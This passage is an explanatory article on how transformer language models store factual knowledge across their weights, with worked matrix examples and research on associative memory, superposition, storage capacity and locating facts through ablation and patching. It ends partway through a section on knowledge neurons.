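# How transformer language models store knowledge in their weights, and why it is measured through proxy tasks

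## What does a transformer contain where a database would hold facts?

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and computes a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. Almost all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network, and they carry a great deal of factual knowledge. Given "The capital of France is", a typical one puts "Paris" at or near the top without using a search engine or reference work. Older question-answering programs looked such answers up in a database. A transformer has a long list of numbers instead of a table of capitals, billions of them in the larger models, and no single number means that Paris is the capital of France.

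### The fact as a record

Researchers usually write a simple fact as a *fact triple* of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (France, capital, Paris). A database can store the triple in one row of a table, and the row has an address. A user can read it with a query that leaves one slot open, such as (France, capital, X), or list every row whose relation is "capital". If the user overwrites "Paris" with "Lyon", every later query for France's capital returns "Lyon". If the user deletes the row, the query returns no entry, which distinguishes a missing fact from a wrong one.

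All this depends on a schema, in which somebody has defined in advance which relations exist and what counts as one fact. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) argues for giving AI systems an external memory of this kind, and its description of a stored fact would fit most ordinary databases. A user can identify each fact individually, retrieve it directly, verify it on its own and update it in one explicit step. A database should also answer consistently, and Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) centre their comparison on this requirement in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*. "What is the capital of France?" and "The capital of France is ___" should lead to the same row and so get the same answer.

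### The same fact in a transformer

The model first splits "The capital of France is" into *tokens*, which are whole words or fragments from a fixed vocabulary. Each token in the vocabulary has its own row in a table of numbers called the embedding matrix, and the model copies the row for each token in the sentence. That row becomes the vector for the token's position, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one.

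These vectors are not enough to predict "Paris". *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a transformer with no layers, which has to predict the next token from the current token alone. At best, it can reproduce statistics about pairs of neighbouring tokens, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack". The prompt here ends in "is", which alone gives no hint of "Paris", so the model needs a way to bring information from "France" to the end of the prompt.

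Attention does that. A transformer is a stack of layers (GPT-3, released in 2020, has 96), and each layer has an attention part followed by an MLP part. The attention part consists of several *heads* working in parallel. At the position of "is", a head compares the vector there with the vectors at that position and all earlier ones, and turns the comparisons into shares that add up to one. It then sums transformed copies of those vectors in proportion to the shares:

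$$\mathrm{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W$$

Here $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$, $a_{ij}$ is the share that position $j$ gets, and $W$ is a matrix of numbers fixed by training. If the share for "France" is large, the final position receives a vector derived mostly from the one at "France".

The *MLP layer*, which many papers call the feed-forward layer, moves nothing between positions. It transforms the vector at each position separately, through a large set of neurons. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write its output as a weighted sum:

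$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_u g(x \cdot k_u)\, v_u$$

Each neuron $u$ in an MLP layer has two vectors learned in training, $k_u$ and $v_u$. The layer takes the dot product of the incoming vector $x$ and $k_u$, which measures how well they match, passes it through a simple non-linear function $g$, and adds $v_u$ to its output, scaled by the result. This can be compared to an associative memory, in which a cue retrieves whatever training has paired with it. Elhage and colleagues give four neurons per dimension of the vector as typical, so a model with vectors of 1,000 numbers would have 4,000 neurons and 8 million trained numbers in one MLP layer.

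Neither part of the layer replaces the vector it works on. Each adds its output to it (leaving aside a rescaling step):

$$x^{\text{mid}} = x + \mathrm{Attn}, \qquad x^{\text{next}} = x^{\text{mid}} + \mathrm{MLP}(x^{\text{mid}})$$

The *residual stream* is the running total, at each position, of the original embedding and the output of every layer so far. Layers affect one another only through this stream. Because these outputs are summed, a single layer's contribution can be hard to recognise. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) examined prompts in which the model must get from a word X to the correct answer Y, such as from a country to its capital. In the model it studied, the output of the tenth MLP layer was almost perpendicular to the directions that stand for X and Y, so on its own it looked unrelated to either. Adding it to the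 stream turned the total away from X and towards Y, and made Y more probable than X for the first time.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by another large matrix, the unembedding matrix, which has one column per token. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, or *logit*. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. For example, if "Paris" scored 12 and "Lyon" scored 9, "Paris" would be about 20 times as probable, since $e^3 \approx 20$.

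A transformer assigns a probability to every possible next token, and these probabilities always sum to one, even when a user asks for the capital of a country that does not exist. Training can make "I don't know" a likely reply, but the model produces those words by scoring tokens, as it does any other reply. Nothing in the mechanism corresponds to a database query returning no rows.

### Weights and activations

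The *weights*, or parameters, are the numbers fixed by training: the embedding and unembedding matrices, the matrices inside the attention heads, and all the $k_u$ and $v_u$. The *activations* are the numbers that the network computes for one particular input, such as the vectors in the residual stream and the output of each neuron. The shares $a_{ij}$ are also activations, although researchers call them "attention weights". Replacing "France" with "Italy" in the prompt changes the activations from that word onward but none of the weights.

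Only the weights persist between runs of the model, so whatever makes it answer "Paris" each time must be in them. But experimenters mostly observe activations, and finding an activation that carries the answer during one run does not show where the weights store the fact.

The token "Paris" does have its own row in the embedding matrix and its own column in the unembedding matrix. These are specific to the token, not to the fact about France, so removing the column would prevent the model from writing "Paris" in any context.

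### Symbolic, local and distributed storage

The idea that a network can hold a fact without a record of it comes from connectionism, a research programme that models thought with networks of simple, neuron-like units and that revived in the 1980s. Much of artificial intelligence then worked with symbols. *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986) gives the standard example of ((agent John) (relation hit) (patient Mary)), an expression in the programming language Lisp that uses the same symbol for John whatever role he plays. In this *symbolic* storage, the program assembles a fact from reusable symbols and stores the resulting expression at some location in memory.

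In *local* storage, a network has one unit for each item, and the connections between units encode how the items relate, so a researcher can point to the unit for France. In *distributed* storage, as defined in *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986), a pattern of activity over many units represents each entity, and each unit helps represent many entities. To store a new item, the network very slightly changes the strengths of a great many connections, the forerunners of a transformer's weights, and each connection helps store many items. Unlike data in computer memory, "patterns which are not active do not exist anywhere"; the network recreates them when given a suitable cue.

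They concluded that if remembering means constructing the most plausible pattern that fits a cue, there is no sharp line between a memory and a confabulation. Both are patterns that the connections favour, and the only difference is that the network has been exposed to the remembered one before.

Hinton's own experiment used 104 fact triples, such as (Colin, aunt, Jennifer), from two family trees of identical shape, one English and one Italian. The network received a person and a relationship and had to produce the second person. Between input and output, it had to represent the first person with only six units, too few to give each of the 24 people their own. After 1,500 passes through 100 of the triples, the network got all 100 right. Hinton then tested it on the four he had held back, and repeated the whole procedure from a different random start. It got all four right in one run and three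 in the other.

He could also see roughly what some of the units encoded. One separated the English from the Italians, another encoded a person's generation, and another encoded the branch of the family. Nobody had given the network these categories. They helped the network express many triples at once, and none of these units stood for a particular triple.

Seven correct answers out of eight is weak evidence for generalisation, and kinship is an easy domain because it follows rules. Capitals mostly do not follow rules, so knowing that Rome is the capital of Italy does not help a network work out that Paris is the capital of France. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart themselves noted that sharing connections helps when similar items behave alike, but causes interference when the task is to remember unrelated items accurately. A language model that holds thousands of capitals and birthplaces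 faces this harder task, and one proposed explanation for how it manages is superposition, in which items get overlapping directions in the same space.

### What "not stored symbolically" denies

A transformer's weights do not contain addressable records. No address leads to (France, capital, Paris), and no command lists all the capitals that a model can produce. Researchers have to infer the contents by giving the model tasks. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) did this with its LAMA test, which turned triples into fill-in-the-blank sentences.

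A transformer also has no schema. Petroni and colleagues counted this as an advantage, since nobody has to decide beforehand which relations a model will cover. But without a schema, nothing marks where one fact ends and the next begins. *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (2026) points out that knowledge also loses its provenance once it is in the weights, so users can no longer cite, audit or cleanly retract it.

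Third, a transformer has no delete operation and so no simple way to overwrite a fact. *KARLA* (2026) measured how long an update takes by changing facts in a copy of the YAGO knowledge base and then asking 1,072 questions, covering 52 relations, whose correct answers matched the altered version. A system that consults the knowledge base needs only the new entries. Getting the same changes into the weights by further training took hundreds of update steps for every model, though larger models adapted faster. This comparison favors the kind of external store that *KARLA* proposes, which is a reason for caution, but the difference follows from the architecture. Some developers now avoid the problem by keeping fewer facts in the weights. *Co-LMLM* (2026), for example, describes models that learn during training to fetch factual passages from an outside index.

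Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart insisted that distributed storage is compatible with specialised modules, each holding its own kind of content in distributed form. Transformers do show several kinds of structure. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared two tasks in which GPT-2 Medium must copy the right word from the prompt rather than recall a fact, and found that 25 of the 32 most important attention heads were the same for both.

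*MicroLens* (2026) decoded the residual stream of a 34-layer model into words, layer by layer, while the model completed prompts that named an American city and asked for the capital of its state. With the more sensitive of its two decoding methods, the state appeared before the capital in 92% of cases, as if the model went from Dallas to Texas to Austin. In 77% of prompts about cities elsewhere in the world, the capital appeared no later than the country, which is the result a memorised shortcut from city to capital would produce. So a transformer does contain structure that can be found, but that structure may differ between two facts that a database would store in adjacent rows.

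Decoding shows what information is present in the activations, but not whether the model uses it. Researchers test that by intervening on the model, and most of the evidence about where facts are stored comes from two kinds of intervention.

*Ablation* switches off part of a network to see what it can no longer do. For example, Elhelo and colleagues set the outputs of selected neurons and attention heads to zero, then check whether the model still answers "What is the capital of France?" and the same question about other countries. Zeroing can push a network into a state that no real input would produce, so some experimenters use an average activation instead.

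*Activation patching* copies activations from one run of the model into another. Elhelo and colleagues replace "France" in the question with meaningless placeholders, so that the model no longer answers "Paris", and then paste in chosen activations from a run on the intact question. If "Paris" returns, those activations carried enough information to restore it. Ferrando and colleagues warn that, with either method, later parts of the network sometimes compensate for the change, which can make an important component look dispensable.

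## How can the same weights hold many facts at once?

A matrix of four numbers can hold two facts, even if neither fact has a number to itself. Each fact is stored as a pattern across the whole matrix, the matrix is the sum of these patterns, and a query retrieves the pattern that matches it best. This is called an *associative memory*, and the idea is much older than the transformer. *The AI Hippocampus* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory in AI systems, describes an early version that John Hopfield published in 1982. In his network, the connections between simple units encode several patterns at once.

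### Two facts in one matrix

Suppose for now that every fact concerns capitals, so that a fact is just a subject paired with an answer. Let the vector $k$ stand for the subject and $v$ for the answer. The product $v k^\top$ is a matrix in which each entry is one number from $v$ times one number from $k$. The memory adds up these products over all the facts:

$$W = \sum_i v_i k_i^\top$$

To query $W$, we multiply it by a subject's vector and take the dot product of the result with each candidate answer's vector. The candidate with the highest dot product is the answer, much as a transformer picks the token with the highest logit.

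Take France as $k_1 = (1, 0)$ and Paris as $v_1 = (0.8, 0.6)$, then Italy as $k_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$ and Rome as $v_2 = (-0.6, 0.8)$. The memory is

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -0.36 & -0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.44 & -0.48 \\ 1.08 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}$$

Querying with France gives $W k_1 = (0.44, 1.08)$, which scores 1.0 against Paris and 0.6 against Rome. Querying with Italy gives $(-0.12, 1.16)$, which scores 0.6 against Paris and 1.0 against Rome. The correct capital scores higher both times, although both entries in the matrix's first column mix the two facts. The 0.44 is 0.8 from France minus 0.36 from Italy, and the 1.08 is 0.6 from France plus 0.48 from Italy. The second column comes from Italy's fact alone, but only because the second entry of France's vector is zero.

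The 0.6 for the wrong capital is *interference*, and its source is visible if the query is written out:

$$W k_1 = v_1 (k_1 \cdot k_1) + v_2 (k_2 \cdot k_1) = v_1 + 0.6\, v_2$$

France's vector overlaps with Italy's by 0.6, so a query about France also returns Rome's vector scaled by 0.6. Perpendicular subject vectors would remove this interference, but a plane can hold only two perpendicular directions, so a third subject has to overlap with at least one of the others.

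If we now add Spain as $(0.8, 0.6)$ and Madrid as $(0, 1)$, the query for France gives Madrid a score of 1.88, Paris 1.48 and Rome 1.24. The query for Italy also returns Madrid. The products for France and Italy are still in the sum unchanged, but the new one outweighs them. The errors arise because Spain's vector lies close to both of the others, not just because there are three facts. Three subjects spaced 120 degrees apart, with answers spaced the same way, would all work, with a score of 1.5 for the right answer and −0.75 for the others.

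### More directions than dimensions

A *feature* here is a property of the input that the network represents as a direction in its activations, for instance that the text is about France. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) defines *superposition* as representing more features than there are dimensions. A space has only as many perpendicular directions as dimensions, so the directions of features in superposition must overlap.

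*Toy Models of Superposition* trained small networks to represent five features, some more important than others, with only two numbers. A ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, came after the two numbers. When features were often present, the network represented the two most important ones as perpendicular directions and ignored the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network represented four features, in two pairs with opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

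Superposition works for features that seldom occur together. If features are arranged as the corners of a pentagon, neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart and overlap by 0.31, while corners further apart overlap by −0.81. When one feature is present, its absent neighbours read 0.31, which a threshold can filter out, and the ReLU sets the negative readings to zero. But when two features that are not neighbours are present together, the absent one between them reads 0.62 and the two present features read only 0.19 each. The subjects of facts fit the requirement of seldom occurring together fairly well, because a model rarely has to represent France and Bolivia at the same position in a text.

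Real models also have far more than two dimensions. A space of $n$ dimensions has only $n$ perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. If a network uses them, a single neuron will respond to several unrelated features, as researchers often observe. Elhage and colleagues studied tiny networks trained on synthetic data, and said it was very unclear what would generalise to real networks.

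### How many facts fit in a matrix

The same near-perpendicular directions let an associative memory hold many more facts than it has dimensions. Two random directions in $d$ dimensions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.03 when $d$ is 1,000. During a query, nearly every stored fact shifts the score of a given wrong answer by about $1/d$, which is the overlap between two subjects times the overlap between two answers. The signs of these shifts are random, so the contributions from $N$ facts largely cancel, leaving about $\sqrt{N}/d$. For 10,000 facts this is 0.1, while the right answer scores 1.0. The highest score among the 10,000 wrong answers might be 0.4 or so, which is still below the right answer's score. With exactly perpendicular subject vectors, the same matrix could hold only 1,000 facts.

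Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) proved an estimate of this kind in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*. If the vectors are random and no two subjects share an answer, a $d \times d$ matrix can hold a number of facts proportional to $d^2$, the number of weights in the matrix, up to logarithmic factors. The plain sum $W$ above achieves this capacity, and one step of gradient descent on a simple objective produces $W$. They describe $W$ as a superposition, in this case of facts in the weights rather than features in the activations.

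In this linear memory, capacity can fall as low as $d$ when subjects share answers. Suppose 5,000 of the 10,000 subjects are people born in London. On a query about anyone else, each of them adds an overlap of about 0.03, with a random sign, to London's score. Together the 5,000 terms come to about 2.2, more than the 1.0 for the right answer. Capitals mostly avoid this problem because they are nearly one-to-one, but many subjects share a birthplace, profession or language.

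No other arrangement can do much better. If each of $N$ subjects has one of $M$ equally likely answers, recording all of them takes $N \log_2 M$ bits, whatever the storage device. For 10,000 facts and 10,000 possible answers, that is about 133,000 bits. Nichani and colleagues used this to show that their capacities are optimal apart from the logarithmic factors. When a memory is too small to hold every fact and some facts come up far more often than others, storing only the most common ones matches their lower bound on the error. These are limits on what weights could hold. Measurements on trained transformers, which are separate evidence, have come out at about two bits per parameter.

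### MLP layers as key-value memories

Multiplying out $Wx$ gives $\sum_i v_i (k_i \cdot x)$. The formula for an MLP layer, $\sum_u g(x \cdot k_u)\, v_u$, differs only in the non-linear function $g$. Because of this similarity, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) calls each neuron's $k_u$ a *key* and its $v_u$ a *value*. MLP layers hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's weights, so if these layers are memories, most of the model is memory. But the formula doesn't show what the keys and values stand for. The matrix above was built so that each term in the sum was a fact, whereas each term in a trained layer is a neuron, and training does not have to store one fact per neuron.

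"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" (Geva et al., 2021) examined what neurons do in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 neurons in each MLP layer. The researchers picked 160 neurons at random and found the 25 passages from the training text that activated each one most strongly. Graduate students looked for patterns in these passages and found at least one for every neuron, with an average of 3.6. In layers 1 to 9, the patterns were mostly superficial, such as passages ending in the word "substitutes". From layer 10 upwards, more of them concerned meaning. For example, one neuron in layer 13 responded to text ending in a range of times, and one in layer 16 responded to text about television programmes.

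They read each value by multiplying it by the unembedding matrix, as if it were the model's final vector, to see which token scored highest. In layers 1 to 10, this token almost never matched the word that followed the neuron's strongest trigger. In the upper layers it matched up to 3.5% of the time, which is thousands of times the chance rate of 0.0004%, though more than 96% of values still did not match. One explanation they offer is that the lower layers represent words differently, so the unembedding matrix is not suited to reading them.

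The patterns found are also not facts. A neuron that responds to television programmes is much less specific than one that responds to France and capitals and promotes "Paris". A typical input also activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in each layer. In every layer, the layer's top token differed from the top token of every individual neuron in at least about 68% of cases. When a neuron's top token did match the layer's, it was a common word such as "the" or "of" 60% of the time.

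The study supports the key-value reading as a description of how the layer computes, but gives little support to the idea that neurons are like entries in an encyclopedia. Looking only at the 25 strongest triggers may also make a neuron look more consistent than it is, since weaker activations contribute to the sum too. Jia and colleagues report a hypothesis that the ReLU's imprecise matching makes unrelated facts more likely to share a key. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still presents the key-value reading as one interpretation of the layer, with added bias terms, one of which goes into the output regardless of the input.

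### Building an MLP that stores facts

Nichani and colleagues constructed weights that store a given list of facts in an MLP with $m$ neurons and vectors of $d$ numbers, and proved that the weights work. The number of facts the MLP can store grows in proportion to $md$, again up to logarithmic factors. They also trained small MLPs by gradient descent, and the largest set of facts that each could recall with 99% accuracy grew at the same rate. Adding neurons therefore increases capacity without lengthening the vectors.

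They then built a one-layer transformer that has to find a subject and a relation among irrelevant tokens and produce the answer. In one version, the attention heads pick out the two relevant tokens and add their vectors, and the MLP maps the sum to the answer. The second version has no MLP. Its attention weights turn "France" into a blend of all the answers about France, such as its capital and its president, and "capital" into a blend of all capitals. Only Paris is in both blends, so it gets the highest score. Either version can answer every question correctly if the number of weights grows with the number of facts. In their trained models, attention weights could also make up for missing MLP weights. Transformers therefore don't have to store facts in MLP layers, and it takes experiments to find where a trained model stores them.

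Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, came closer to the theoretical limit. A *Hebbian* memory is a sum of products like $W$, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed that connections strengthen between neurons that are active together. They proved that an MLP is a Hebbian memory of a more general kind, which compares a query with stored subjects through a function $K$, the *kernel*, where $W$ uses a plain dot product. With $v_i$ as the right answer for subject $i$, its lead over a rival $v_j$ splits into two parts:

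$$\gamma_{i,j} = \underbrace{(v_i - v_j) \cdot v_i \; K(k_i, k_i)}_{\text{signal}} + \underbrace{\sum_{t \neq i} (v_i - v_j) \cdot v_t \; K(k_t, k_i)}_{\text{cross-talk}}$$

In the example with France and Italy, the signal is 1 and the cross-talk is −0.6, so Paris scores 0.4 higher than Rome. The MLP that Garcia and colleagues constructed approximates a kernel that squares the dot product. Squaring turns the overlap of 0.6 into 0.36 and widens the gap to 0.64. A typical overlap in 1,000 dimensions shrinks from 0.03 to 0.001. A non-linear layer helps largely because it suppresses weak matches much more than strong ones.

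With random, evenly spread vectors, this MLP stores $F$ facts in a number of weights proportional to $F \log F$, which is the best possible rate if each weight carries a fixed number of bits. The proof allows the weights to be exact real numbers, and limited precision adds another logarithmic factor. A refined version needed 10 to 104 times fewer weights than the construction by Nichani and colleagues for the same number of facts. It still needed 6 to 10 times more than an MLP trained by gradient descent, so training evidently produces more compact arrangements than researchers can write down.

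A barely positive lead is also not enough inside a transformer, because attention mixes some of the surrounding text into the subject's vector, so the MLP never receives that vector exactly. When Garcia and colleagues put a fact-storing MLP behind a trained attention layer, the MLP stored every fact as soon as all the leads were positive, but the transformer kept making mistakes until the leads were well above zero. Real language models have clustered vectors, which shrink the leads further. All of these results are for a single layer, and the capacity theorems are for MLPs that the researchers constructed.

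Training may not find good weights easily, even when they exist. Nichani and colleagues proved that a simplified attention model goes through a stage in which it uses the relation and ignores the subject, so it answers a question about the capital of France with a capital that could belong to any country. In *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings*, Vural, Bietti and colleagues (2026) studied a one-layer transformer that must find one informative token in a sequence and recall its partner. Shorter vectors overlap more, which stores more facts per weight but requires more training examples. For short sequences, the model can reach the best possible storage with hardly more data than it takes to see every token once. For long sequences, it must either store fewer facts per weight or train on more data. They analysed only the first three steps of training, though longer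 runs followed a similar pattern. They also proved that part of the trade-off affects any method that learns from the gradients of the untrained model.

### Facts in the geometry of the embeddings

In all these constructions, the subject's vector is a random label. The vector for France contains no information about France, so the matrices that process it have to supply the facts. But a transformer learns its embeddings and could store the facts in them.

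*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) shows how the same weights can hold many facts. The setup has $N$ subjects and $R$ relations, and each relation pairs the subjects at random with $N$ possible attributes. Each subject's embedding consists of $R$ blocks, and each block is a code for one attribute. France would have one block for Paris, one for French and one for the euro. A code that tells $N$ attributes apart only needs to be about $\log N$ long, just as 12 binary digits can number 4,096 items. The whole embedding therefore needs a dimension of order $R \log N$, and doubling the number of subjects adds only a fixed number of dimensions.

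The MLP then has much less to do. Given the relation "capital", it passes the capital block through and suppresses the others. A ReLU can do this if a large negative number is first added to the other blocks. The MLP needs only about $R \log N$ neurons and stores no facts about France or any other place.

This reduces computation but not storage. Each of the $N$ subjects has a row of about $R \log N$ numbers in the embedding matrix, so the matrix holds about $NR \log N$ numbers, roughly what the counting argument requires. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that the total parameter count is similar to that of an associative memory. The model does less computation because it can look up one row of a table without multiplying anything by the rest of it.

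To test whether ordinary training arrives at this solution, they trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects, with 2 to 16 relations. With learned embeddings, 128 dimensions were enough to memorise all the facts. With embeddings frozen at random values, memorising 16 relations took 512 dimensions. They also trained models on 8 relations and up to 32,768 subjects. The dimension needed grew with the logarithm of the number of subjects when the embeddings were learned, and much faster when they were frozen.

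The researchers tested the MLP's role most directly by giving it new facts. For each relation, they fitted a linear map that read the attribute off the subject's embedding. They then drew new random facts, ran the maps in reverse to calculate embeddings that would encode them, and replaced the old embeddings with these. Without any retraining, the MLP answered questions about the new facts with substantial accuracy, which a lookup table for the old facts could not have done.

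Garcia and colleagues got the opposite result from a one-layer transformer that had learned to name each book's author using a frozen MLP that already held the facts. They changed 10% of the facts by swapping in a different MLP and leaving the rest of the model alone, and scored 0.999 out of 1 on a measure that rewards changing the intended facts and nothing else. The two results are compatible because each model held its facts where its set-up encouraged them to go. Garcia and colleagues put the facts in the MLP before training the rest of the model, whereas Ravfogel and colleagues left the embeddings free to learn them.

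An overfull model also makes different mistakes. When Ravfogel and colleagues gave their models too few dimensions for 16 relations, 78–84% of the errors were attributes of the right subject for the wrong relation, as if a model asked for the capital of France had answered "euro". The rate expected by chance is 0.37%. At similar overall accuracy, such mistakes made up 84% of errors with learned embeddings and 39% with frozen random ones.

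Questions that chain several relations, such as "Who is the mother of the wife of x?", are harder for this arrangement. The embedding of x holds the wife's name, but the name of her mother is in the wife's own embedding. To answer a chain of $k$ relations in one go, a model needs either an MLP wide enough to act as a lookup table or embeddings that hold every possible chain, about $R^k$ attributes per subject. Ravfogel and colleagues proved a lower bound close to these sizes. If the model first writes down the wife's name, the next step starts from her embedding, and a network built for single relations is nearly enough. This is one theoretical reason why thinking could help a model recall facts.

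The evidence is thinner for large language models. Ravfogel and colleagues tested five, with up to 14 billion parameters, by fitting linear maps from the activations at the subject's last token to the unembedding column of the answer's first token. They then tried the maps on an independent set of facts, limited to those that a model seemed to know. In each of three models, the best layer put the right token first 53–55% of the time, against 14–18% for always guessing the most common answer. So the activations contain many attributes that a linear map can extract. But the researchers point out that this is only a correlation, and that their causal tests all come from small models trained on random facts. The signal was also much weaker in the input embeddings than in the middle and later layers. A name like "Marie Curie" spans several tokens and has no row of its own in the embedding matrix,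 so the layers have to assemble its vector. Early MLP layers could do this by acting as key-value memories, and a later layer could then select the attribute, in which case both accounts would be partly right.

### Reading a fact off the weights

Even the two-by-two matrix cannot be read like a table. Someone who knows the vectors for France and Paris can calculate the pair's score of 1.0, but that is the same as running the query. France and Rome score 0.6, though nobody stored that pair, so a score means little until it is compared with the scores of other candidate answers. Without the vectors, the matrix does not determine which facts went into it, because storing two entirely different facts would produce the same $W$. One would link $(1, 0)$ to $(0.44, 1.08)$, and the other would link $(0, 1)$ to $(-0.48, 0.64)$.

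Switching off part of the matrix can also mislead. The first column holds the fact about France and part of the fact about Italy, so setting it to zero wipes out the answer for France and lowers Rome's score for Italy from 1.0 to 0.64. Because Rome still wins, someone who checks only the top answers could conclude that the column stores only the fact about France.

You can convert the value vector of a neuron in an MLP layer into a list of the words it favours, as Geva and colleagues did. But if most predictions come from hundreds of neurons acting together, these lists will not contain most of the facts. The proof that MLPs are Hebbian memories rewrites the layer as a sum over a set of inputs and the layer's outputs for them. The algebra works for any sufficiently varied set of inputs, whether or not they appeared in training, so the proof doesn't provide a list of the stored facts either.

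The geometric account comes closest to describing a record, since it places everything about a subject in one row of the embedding matrix. But to read the row, a researcher has to fit a separate map for each relation, using subjects whose attributes are already known. In the large models that Ravfogel and colleagues tested, the maps worked best on vectors from about 50–80% of the way through the network. Those vectors are activations, so a researcher who finds an attribute such as Paris in them still doesn't know which weights it came from.

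## Can a recalled fact be traced to particular parts of the network?

Researchers can trace a recalled fact to particular parts of a transformer to some extent. They can roughly follow its path through the network, and in one model they can disrupt the recall of facts about Barack Obama by interfering with a single neuron. But the parts they find vary with the model, the wording of the prompt and the kind of intervention. Recall can also depend on parts that help retrieve a fact without storing it.

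### Three stages of recall

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) studied how a model completes prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". It concluded that recall typically has three stages. Early MLP layers add information about Beats Music to the vector at the last token of its name. Information about the relation, here ownership, reaches the final position of the prompt. Attention heads there then extract "Apple" from the vector for Beats Music.

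The experiments used two models, a 48-layer GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and a 28-layer GPT-J with 6 billion. The prompts came from CounterFact, a dataset of facts written as unfinished sentences. For each model, the experiments used about 1,200 prompts that it already completed correctly.

*Attention knockout* tracks how information reaches the final position by blocking that position's attention to chosen earlier positions. The experiments did this over nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. Blocking attention to the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other tokens, which express the relation, cut it by 35–45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore reaches the final position before information about the subject, and the trend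 was the same whichever came first in the sentence.

To see what the subject's vector contains, the researchers decoded it into tokens with the unembedding matrix. For "Iron Man" at layer 40 of GPT-2, the highest-scoring tokens included "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark". They compared the top 50 tokens for each subject with the less common words in Wikipedia paragraphs about it. In the upper layers, close to half of the tokens matched. For the average of the subject's input embeddings, only about 4% matched in GPT-2, so the layers must supply most of this information. Zeroing the outputs of ten consecutive early MLP layers at the subject's last token lowered the match rate by about 88%, while zeroing attention outputs lowered it by less than 30%.

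They tested the extraction stage by decoding what each layer adds at the final position. In GPT-2, the model's answer was the top token decoded from at least one layer's attention output in 68.2% of prompts, compared with 31.3% for MLP outputs. In these attention cases, the answer ranked about 1,000th, on average, among the tokens decoded from the subject's vector, so the attention heads do more than copy the most prominent token. Extraction also depends on the earlier stage, since the extraction rate dropped by up to half when the researchers gave the heads a version of the subject's vector from an early layer.

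Attention seems to store some facts in its own weights as well as retrieve facts stored in MLP layers. For 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found an attention head whose weights alone placed the answer among its ten strongest associations for one of the subject's tokens.

The evidence for the stages is good but doesn't isolate individual layers. Zeroing ten layers at once shows that something in that range matters, but not which layer. Decoding with the unembedding matrix is approximate, especially in early layers. The balance between MLP layers and attention may also depend on the model family. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early MLP layers are important in GPT-style models, but reports that factual associations are concentrated more in attention in models based on Alibaba's Qwen.

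In a 2023 post, *Fact Finding: Attempting to Reverse-Engineer Factual Recall on the Neuron Level*, Nanda and colleagues tried to explain factual recall at the level of neurons. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, credit the post with identifying a step before enrichment, in which early attention layers combine the tokens of a name at its last token. For "Angela Merkel", the position of the last token would then represent the whole name. But Hochman and colleagues count the post among the studies that map the general flow of information, and they consider it still unclear exactly how a model retrieves a fact from its parameters.

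### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues had made the bolder claim, in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021), that a few neurons express each fact. They studied BERT, a transformer that Google trained to fill in blanks in text. Their version has 12 layers with 3,072 MLP neurons each, or 36,864 in total. They gave it cloze prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___" and scored how much each neuron contributed to the right answer.

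Let $P(w)$ be the probability of the right answer when one neuron's activation is set to $w$, and let $\bar w$ be its usual activation for that prompt. The score is

$$\mathrm{Attr} = \bar w \int_0^1 P'(\alpha \bar w)\, d\alpha = P(\bar w) - P(0)$$

The integral adds up the changes in the probability of the right answer as the neuron's activation rises from zero to its usual value, so a high score means that switching off this neuron alone makes the right answer less likely. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral in 20 steps.

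A neuron could score highly because it helps with grammar or with one particular phrase. To filter out such neurons, the researchers used about nine wordings of each fact and kept only neurons that scored highly for most of them. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, which they called *knowledge neurons*. That number partly reflects their choice of filter, which they adjusted for each relation until the average fell between two and five. Most of the neurons were in the top layers.

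Setting the activations of a fact's knowledge neurons to zero reduced the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. For comparison, the researchers zeroed about as many neurons per fact that they had picked just for having high activations, and the probability fell by only 1.5%. Some of this difference is expected, because they had picked the knowledge neurons for lowering the answer's probability when switched off.

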